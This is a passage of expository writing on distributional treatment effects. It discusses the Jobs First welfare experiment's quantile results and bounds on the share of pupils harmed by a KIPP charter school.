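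Sometimes a sample is large enough to show that dominance fails even though the average barely changes. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes found this in Connecticut's Jobs First welfare reform (*What Mean Impacts Miss*, 2006). The old programme cut a woman's benefits as her earnings rose. Jobs First let her earn up to the federal poverty line without losing any benefits, but normally stopped her payments after 21 months.

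The experiment followed women from two welfare offices for about four years. Bitler and colleagues measured quarterly income as earnings plus cash welfare and food stamps. They compared the programmes before anyone could reach the time limit and afterwards:

| Percentile of quarterly income | Difference in quarters 1–7 | Old programme, quarters 8–16 | Jobs First, quarters 8–16 | Difference in quarters 8–16 |
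|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20th | +$100 | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 30th | $0 | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| 40th | +$150 | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 50th | +$150 | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 60th | +$350 | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
| 70th | +$550 | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 80th | +$700 | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 90th | +$750 | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |
| **Average** | **+$294** | **$2,733** | **$2,748** | **+$14** |

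Before the time limit, incomes under Jobs First were at least as high as under the old programme at every reported percentile. Afterwards, average income differed by $14, far less than the standard error of $78, but incomes under Jobs First were lower from the 19th to the 42nd percentile and higher over most of the upper half. Average benefits were $98 lower than under the old programme, and average earnings were $112 higher. Economic theory predicts that extra earnings will more than replace lost benefits for some women and not for others.

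To check whether chance could explain the pattern, Bitler and colleagues used Abadie's method of resampling as if the programmes had identical effects. They drew whole women rather than single quarters, because one woman's income in different quarters is related. They tested two ranges of percentiles, first by how many differences had a given sign and then by the size of the largest:

| Hypothesis | p-value, number of differences | p-value, largest difference |
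|---|---|---|
| No losses from the 19th to the 38th percentile | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| No gains from the 48th to the 88th percentile | 0.065 | 0.009 |

These ranges closely match where the estimates were negative and positive. If the researchers chose them after seeing the estimates, the p-values overstate the evidence. Firpo and colleagues' test covered the whole distribution and did not reject dominance by Jobs First, but it measured income differently.

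If a percentile really is lower under Jobs First, some incomes must be lower than they would have been under the old programme. Since the table compares quarters, one woman could lose in some quarters and gain in others. But Bitler and colleagues report similar results for each woman's average income over the period, which supports their conclusion that some women lost overall.

Because women may have changed rank, the table does not show that those who would have been at the 30th percentile lost $300 each. The share of women who lost could also be smaller or larger than 24 per cent, even though there were losses at 24 percentiles. Bitler and colleagues point out that it would not necessarily be good news if few women lost, because their losses would then be particularly large.

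Dividing the women into groups did little to show which women lost. The average effect was almost the same for women who had finished high school and those who had not, and effects varied as much across percentiles within each group as in the whole sample. In a later paper, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated what women would have earned if Jobs First had changed earnings by the same amount for everyone in a subgroup. The simulated earnings matched the pattern in the experiment poorly.

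### How many pupils a charter school harmed

When one distribution does dominate, a further assumption can narrow the range for how many people lose. Frandsen and Lefgren (2021), in *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects*, studied a school in Lynn, Massachusetts, run by the Knowledge Is Power Program (KIPP), whose charter schools have long days and strict standards of behaviour. The school had more applicants than places, so it admitted pupils by lottery.

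The study covered 117 applicants who won a place and 59 who did not. About 85 per cent of the winners enrolled. Using the lottery to correct for pupils' choices, Frandsen and Lefgren estimated that attending KIPP raised maths scores by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The gains at different quantiles ranged from 0.1 to 1.15 standard deviations, so the distribution of scores at KIPP dominated that at other schools. If every pupil had kept the same rank, KIPP would have lowered nobody's maths score. Without any assumption about ranks, it could have lowered the scores of up to 68 per cent of pupils.

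Frandsen and Lefgren assume instead that the potential outcomes are *mutually stochastically increasing*. If one pupil would score higher than another at an ordinary school, her distribution of possible scores at KIPP must weakly dominate the other pupil's. This means she is at least as likely to reach any given score there, though the other pupil may still overtake her. The same must hold in reverse for a pupil who would score higher at KIPP, whose distribution of possible scores at an ordinary school must weakly dominate.

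To see how this limits harm, take a pupil who would score y at an ordinary school. Pupils who would score lower there are at least as likely as she is to score y or less at KIPP. Her chance of doing so is therefore no greater than the average chance among everyone who would score y or less at an ordinary school:

P(Y1 ≤ y | Y0 = y) ≤ P(Y1 ≤ y | Y0 ≤ y) ≤ F1(y)/F0(y).

The second step holds because the pupils who would score y or less at both schools cannot outnumber those who would score that low at KIPP. If half of pupils would score y or less at an ordinary school and a fifth would at KIPP, her risk of harm is at most 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent.

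Averaging such limits over all pupils gives the following ranges for the fraction harmed. The covariates include earlier maths scores, sex, ethnicity and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches:

| Assumption | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| None about the coupling | 0 to 68% | 5 to 49% |
| Mutually stochastically increasing scores | 0 to 47% | 7 to 33% |

A slower calculation, which looks for the single coupling that is worst for all pupils together, reduces the 47 per cent to 40. With covariates and the assumption, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fraction harmed runs from 2 to 41 per cent, so most pupils probably benefited. The lower limits of 5 and 7 per cent suggest that KIPP lowered some pupils' scores, much as Kallus found for the French counselling programmes. But the sample is small, so chance gaps between the curves may have inflated these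 limits.

The limits also depend on how well a pupil would have done elsewhere. These figures use the assumption and the covariates, with effects in standard deviations:

| Percentile at an ordinary school | Greatest possible risk of harm at KIPP | Smallest possible average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 13% | +1.03 |
| 25th | 16% | +0.77 |
| 50th | 25% | +0.48 |
| 75th | 46% | +0.18 |
| 90th | 59% | +0.03 |

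The weakest pupils were therefore very likely to gain, while the data leave open whether most of the strongest did.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, but it implies that the two potential scores are not negatively correlated. The covariates provide some evidence about that. Frandsen and Lefgren predicted each pupil's score at KIPP and at an ordinary school from her earlier maths score and background. The two predictions had a correlation of 0.947. They explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores at KIPP and 63 per cent at ordinary schools.

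The remaining variation could in principle be negatively correlated. If R1² and R0² are the shares explained, the overall correlation must still be positive when the correlation between the predictions is greater than

√[(1 − R1²)(1 − R0²)/(R1²R0²)].

The threshold here is 0.71, so the estimates imply a positive correlation between the potential scores. The test would have rejected the assumption only if the correlation between the predictions had been below −0.71. The test therefore misses moderate violations, and it cannot detect any violation if the covariates predict scores poorly.

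A positive correlation is also weaker than the assumption, which must hold across the whole range of scores. The limit of 33 per cent requires a stronger version of the assumption, which must hold among pupils with the same earlier scores and background. Testing that would require predictors that the study had not already used. Frandsen and Lefgren chose applicants from 2006–07 because earlier research suggested that KIPP's average effect was largest for them. Where the average effect is smaller, the range for the fraction harmed will usually be wider.
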